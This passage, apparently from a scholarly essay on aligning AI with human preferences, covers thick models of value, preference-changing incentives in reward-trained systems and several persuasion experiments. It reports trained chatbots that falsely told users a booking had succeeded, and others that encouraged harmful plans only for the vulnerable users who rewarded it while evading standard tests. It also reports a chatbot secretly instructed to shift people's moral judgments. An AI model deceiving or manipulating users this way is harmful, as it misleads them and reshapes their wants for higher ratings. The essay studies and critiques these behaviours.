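In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI systems more detailed descriptions of what people value. They call these thick models of value, after the philosophers' term for concepts, such as honesty, that both describe and evaluate. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure. A record of her choices looks the same either way, but a thick model would also include what she finds worthwhile about her work and how that fits with her other values. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user asking about health hopes for vitality and joy, not just a longer life.

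They want institutions to use such models too. At present, they say, a social media company can turn a user's wish for meaningful connection into a count of daily active users, which investors then turn into quarterly revenue. They also doubt that a written list of principles is enough, because vague principles often fail in unforeseen situations.

Edelman and colleagues object that economists who correct people's preferences for errors or addiction rely on standards from outside their theory. Their own approach also has to separate values from passing fads and addictions, and they suggest doing this by looking for things that "most people would recognize as legitimate values". Like Reichlin's test for an objective list, this makes what counts as a value for one person depend partly on majority opinion. It could therefore exclude what matters most to the man who loves counting blades of grass.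 They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

An older proposal would correct people's preferences instead of describing them in more detail. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more like the people they hope to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

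This proposal inherits the problems of full-information theories, such as the possibility that differently informed versions of the monk would never agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result adds another. To work out what someone would want without her errors, the AI must first separate her errors from her values, which it can't do by observing her behavior unless its designers supply some assumptions. The designers would therefore have a large say in which of her wishes counted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it is far from clear how anyone could put the proposal into practice.

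Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a more limited appeal to people's aspirations. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but give better ratings to replies that agree with them. They think developers should train a system to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. The system could adapt to people's different values within those limits. They would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers. The user's goal would determine which result matters.

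Kazeev and Phan worry that participants in Zhi-Xuan's negotiations could approve bribery or dishonesty if enough of them favored it. They also see a danger in judging a system only by results. Patients who overestimate a treatment's benefits may be more likely to stick to it, so a system trained to improve their health might learn to exaggerate those benefits. They describe flattery and this kind of paternalism as mirror images, and rule out both by forbidding the system to deceive people, even for their own good.

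It is less clear that people share the aspirations these limits are supposed to express. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted an AI to behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. But some people meant that the AI should cite its sources, others that it should rely on experts, and others that it should be willing to give unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. The survey somewhat supports Kazeev and Phan on honesty, but it doesn't show what an honest chatbot should do when experts and popular opinion disagree.

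Their limit on illegal conduct depends even less on what people want. They acknowledge that bribery is an ordinary way of getting things done in some places, but would forbid AI systems to help with it even there, because they think predictable laws, applied equally to everyone, help societies prosper. That may well be a good reason, but it overrules the preferences of some people who have come to rely on bribery.

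### The case for staying with preferences

Each of these proposals lets someone decide that a person's preference isn't good enough. Defenders of preferences can object, as Harsanyi did, that a person's own wants should be the final test of what is good for her. They can't claim that training on ratings is neutral, because a company chooses the raters and the questions they answer. Even so, an adult who asks for short answers should not usually have to show that short answers express her deeper values.

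Asking people more precise questions would also deal with some of the conflicts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone might want a candid opinion of her business plan but only comfort after a funeral. A simple choice between two replies doesn't capture this part of her preferences, but a company could ask her about it instead of deciding for her when candor is best.

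The experiments on sycophancy don't show that we should give up on preferences either. Someone may like a flattering reply and also want an accurate one, and a rating at the end of a chat gives too much weight to the first preference. A company could ask her again a month later, when she knows whether her friend has forgiven her. It could also ask which reply she would have wanted if she turned out to be in the wrong. Kazeev and Phan agree that the second kind of question is an improvement, but point out that the answers still depend on what she believes.

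Later ratings won't help people who never discover that the advice was bad. They also won't help much where users can't judge an answer even afterwards. A legal opinion can be fluent, confident and long but still wrong, and Kazeev and Phan note that people without expertise tend to rely on these qualities when they judge an answer.

A desire theorist has a good answer to this, because on her theory satisfaction is not a feeling. If a man wants his will to be valid, a lawyer can check whether the chatbot's advice would make it valid, and the lawyer's verdict is better evidence than the man's rating. This is close to Kazeev and Phan's idea of judging advice by results, and the standard is still the man's own goal. This approach works less well when he has no definite goal, or when months of conversation with the chatbot have helped shape his goal.

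## AI systems that can change the preferences they are scored on

A man who talks to the same chatbot for months may rate it more highly over time. The chatbot may have become better at giving him what he wants, or he may have come to want what it was already giving him. The ratings rise either way, so a company that looks only at ratings can't tell which has happened.

Training can favor changing users over serving them, even if nobody at the company intends this. Training makes a system do more of whatever led to high scores, so if steering users towards easily satisfied tastes raises later scores, and the training gives credit for those scores, the system will do more steering. Researchers call this an incentive to influence users. It exists whenever changing a user would raise the score, even if the system has no plan to change anyone. Sycophancy also raises scores, but it may leave a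 user's desires unchanged. A system that fully followed the incentive to influence users would make them want whatever happens, as the desire machine does.

### A user whose standards can change

In the usual mathematical model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the world changes as the system acts, but the rule for scoring its actions stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring rule change as well. At each step of their model:

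1. The world is in some state s, and the user is in some cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world moves to a new state s′ and the user to a new cognitive state θ′, with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a.
4. The step gets a score R(s, a, s′), as judged from some cognitive state.

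The model does not specify which of the user's cognitive states should be used to score a step. The same step may score differently under her past, present and future states, so the designer has to choose among them.

Since θ includes beliefs and moods, it can change while a person's basic desires stay the same. Someone who stops wanting a fruit because he learns it is rotten has a new θ, but he still wants to eat something that tastes good.

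Suppose Ines watches videos in the evening. A video service can go on showing her lectures about ice sheets, or it can draw her into clips of celebrities quarrelling, which are in endless supply. Each week of viewing gets these scores:

| | By her present standards | By the standards she would have after a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lectures, with her tastes as they are | 6 | 6 |
| Quarrels, with her tastes shifted | 2 | 9 |

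Suppose also that the shift takes one week, so that she judges the first week of quarrels by her old standards and the rest by her new ones. Over ten weeks, the totals depend on whose standards the designer uses:

| Standards used for scoring | Lectures | Quarrels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her initial ones, every week | 60 | 20 |
| Her current ones, each week | 60 | 2 + (9 × 9) = 83 |
| Her final ones, every week | 60 | 90 |

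A designer who scores by Ines's initial standards would keep the lectures, while one who scores by her current or final standards would have the service shift her tastes. The simple desire theory gives largely the same result as scoring by her current standards, because it counts what she wants at the time she gets it. A desire theorist who thinks the quarrels are worse for her needs another explanation, perhaps one based on the source of her new taste.

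With current standards, the answer also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two weeks the lectures score 12 and the quarrels 11, but over three weeks the quarrels score 20 and the lectures 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the user can shift from one set of standards to another but not back. If the best long-run average score after the shift is higher than any without it, then shifting the user gives a higher total score over a long enough period, however much it lowers the score at first.

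### The candidate rules

Engineers use all three kinds of scoring, at least roughly. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots to scoring by final standards, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. A company that learns a user's preferences once, then trains a system to satisfy them for a long time, scores the system by her initial standards.

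A system that scores by Ines's initial standards apparently gains nothing by changing what she wants later. But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds. If a man who starts out believing in conspiracy theories wants to see more of them, a system that scores by his initial standards will keep showing them to him, and will try to win him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining the system now and then may not help, because once the video service has shifted Ines's tastes, a new survey of her preferences will show that she loves quarrels.

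Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences can even lead it to change the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Living as a poet would make him hate being one, but the assistant would still keep him writing because it is scored by what he wanted at the start.

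They consider five other rules. The middle column below assumes that, without the service, Ines's tastes would not change and she would find the same lectures herself.

| Rule | Choice for Ines | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score by the standards she would have had without the system | Lectures | Rules out helping her to better standards, and can still allow harmful influence |
| Score by her current standards, but leave them to develop as they would have without the system | Lectures | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |
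| Score only the immediate step by her current standards | Lectures | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Score by the standards the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which standards are correct |
| Act only if all her possible standards rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Lectures | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

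Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, and a recommender trained only to maximize immediate clicks isn't penalized for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait. Training over longer periods may therefore remove this bad kind of influence, but it may also reward another.

The last rule in the table is their own proposal, and they add that the system should not pick an option if another is better by some of Ines's standards and worse by none. The rule is very cautious, but how cautious depends on what "inaction" means. Suppose that without the service Ines would watch nothing, and that both versions of her score this at 0. Then the lectures (6 and 6) and the quarrels (2 and 9) both beat inaction by both sets of standards. Compared with each other, each option is better by one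 set and worse by the other, so the rule permits the service to shift her tastes.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. They also note that we can't tell from the scores alone which changes are bad. If we replaced the quarrels with a statistics course that Ines would find tedious now (2) and come to love (9), the table of scores would be the same, but most people would be glad if she changed. So a rule based only on the scores must treat the course and the quarrels alike.

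### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

The model shows that a designer can reward influence by accident. Experiments can test whether training actually finds strategies that exert such influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

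In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They tended to give the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted this, and after training it often told them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the chatbots before and after training.

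Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behavior had little effect in the therapy setting, even when these made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead.

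This is good evidence that training can find ways to exploit a rating, although the researchers had deliberately made the simulated ratings exploitable. It is weaker evidence that training will find ways to change what people want. The false claim about the booking raised the rating by creating a false belief, and the chatbot in the therapy setting encouraged harmful plans that the simulated users already wanted to carry out. Slowly changing someone's tastes raises ratings mainly over longer periods, and when Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, the training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harmful behavior.

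*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign for a good social cause changed what users engaged with. The recommender system learned from the new behavior and adjusted their feeds, so engagement remained different after the campaign ended. However, the users may have wanted the same things throughout and simply clicked on what the new feed offered.

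### What chatbots have changed in real people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well AI can change people's opinions and get them to give money to charity. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something neutral did. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

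The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

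When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of the 2,782 who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give.

These experiments did not measure basic desires, and the results can be explained without any change in them. Someone who supports a policy because he wants shorter hospital queues may turn against it on hearing that it would lengthen them. Someone who has always wanted children to be safe may donate more after hearing what a pound can buy. The number of claims mattered, which suggests that the AI mostly changed people's beliefs. Researchers could check this by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing which opinions went back.

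A chatbot can also change whom people want to talk to without trying to persuade them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to the AI also led some people who had first preferred a human to choose an AI next time.

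The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This makes it less likely that the change in the short chats was just a passing reaction to the last conversation.

In the short chats, people's beliefs changed along with their preferences. They found the AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. If they had wanted comfort without judgment all along, they had learned of a new way to get it, and what they learned may have been true. People who confide in a chatbot for years might gradually stop caring about confiding in friends. That would be closer to a change in basic desires, but a month is too short to show it.

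Shi and colleagues also found that people who had asked for an AI enjoyed talking to it more than people who had asked for a human and got an AI. The replies to the two groups showed no difference in empathy when assessed by a language model. So a company might be able to raise its ratings by getting more people to want an AI, without improving the replies. But the people who asked for an AI may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing someone's preference would raise the rating they give.

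The experiment that comes closest to changing people's values is much smaller. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to make them stricter if they had rated the act below the midpoint and more lenient if they had rated it above. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

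When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, so the ratings might have moved without it. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out. With so few people, the experiment would still be worth repeating with a chatbot that sometimes pushed them away from the middle.

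Even if the result holds up, a rating of a manager in a story is a moral judgment that may depend partly on beliefs about how much harm favoritism does. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which might be expected to change if people had come to care more or less about such wrongs.

Researchers have shown separately that training can exploit simulated ratings and that chatbots can change real people's opinions, choices and moral judgments. They have not shown that a system trained for high ratings gave real users new basic desires. But hardly anyone has measured basic desires, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

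### Limiting how far a system moves people

A designer could penalize a system for changing people, or forbid it to change them beyond a certain limit. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to compare a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as using the system as little as possible:

total influence = the sum, over time, of the distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline

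The designer sets a maximum for this total and another for the distance at any one time. Suppose Ines's interest in quarrels would stay at 1 out of 10 without the video service, but rises to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive weeks with it. The distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. A maximum of 6 would stop the service in the fourth week. But if her interest then stayed at 4 with no further encouragement, the distance of 3 would be added again every week. Over a long enough period, any lasting change, however small, would exceed the maximum total.

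The formula also compares averages over possible outcomes, so a system that was equally likely to make Ines a zealot for either of two opposed parties might leave her expected preferences unchanged. Nobody can observe her preferences directly, so the designer has to infer them from what she does and says, which brings back the problem of separating her values from her mistakes.

A bigger objection is that the limit treats all changes of the same size alike. If the statistics course raises Ines's interest in statistics from 1 to 5, that counts as much toward the limit as the quarrels did. A designer who forbade all influence would forbid teaching and most therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

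Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, so an AI tutor could change Ines about as much as a good teacher would. This is sensible, but it works because we already think that good teachers change people for the better. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The penalty can keep a system close to a baseline, but someone still has to decide which baseline is good.

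### Asking for consent

We can distinguish the two cases by consent, though not by their scores. Ines might sign up for the statistics course knowing that it is meant to make her enjoy statistics, but refuse to let a video service give her a taste for quarrels. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't directly represent a preference about being influenced. They suggest extending it so that a person can also judge changes in their standards by those same standards, as Paul does when he dreads losing his love of art.

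Consent has to come before the change. The coach who conditioned Clare to approve of conditioning could easily have got her permission afterwards. Who asks also matters, since an AI that persuades better than champion debaters could probably talk many people into agreeing. A company could reduce this risk by asking for consent in a short, fixed text before the system has adapted to the user.

Even people who gave well-informed consent can later change their minds. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her earlier request was pointless, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult about her own dinner. She could have agreed in advance to a way out, such as a day's delay before the earlier request lapses. The delay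 would stop a passing craving from undoing her plan without binding her forever.

Consent works less well for influence that nobody plans. A feed changes people through thousands of small recommendations, and no one could ask permission for each one. Users could agree to all of them at once through terms of service that say the product may affect their preferences, but this would show very little about which changes they accept. People may also be unable to judge a change in advance, as with the monk who has no idea what a gardener's life would be like.

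### Protecting how preferences form

Other proposals try to protect the process by which people come to want things. Kanwal and Tran put their limit on influence alongside four further conditions:

- the system should not put a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values into lasting conflict;
- she should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it;
- the beliefs that shape her preferences should not become less accurate;
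- when the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The condition about looking back uses Ines's final standards, so it has the same weakness as scoring by them. If the video service shifts her tastes completely, she may look back with approval. Her wants may no longer conflict, because she has lost interest in the lectures, and she may have no false beliefs about the celebrities. The service could then meet three of the four conditions. Whether it could go ahead would depend on how much influence the designer allows and how far the service must keep her old options open.

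The condition about beliefs is more useful than this example suggests, because much real manipulation relies on falsehood. It would rule out the false claim about the booking but still let a tutor change what Ines enjoys. Outsiders can also check it without first agreeing on what is good for her. Users probably can't enforce it through their ratings. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt that their persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

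Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They don't settle how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much conflict or regret to tolerate, or which baseline to use, and they say these choices involve value judgments as well as facts.

### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

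The law doesn't prohibit ordinary teaching, because a good teacher improves people's ability to make informed decisions and doesn't usually harm them. But its test concerns decisions and harm, not desires. A regulator who wanted to act for Ines would have to show that the video service used a forbidden technique and that watching quarrels every evening did her significant harm, even though she would say she had never enjoyed her evenings more.

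The ban on exploiting vulnerable people is also narrower than it sounds. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained singled out users who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and neither trait is among the vulnerabilities the law lists. A regulator would have an easier case against the booking chatbot, since it deceived people about a fact that anyone could check, but would still have to show that missing the trip was a significant harm.
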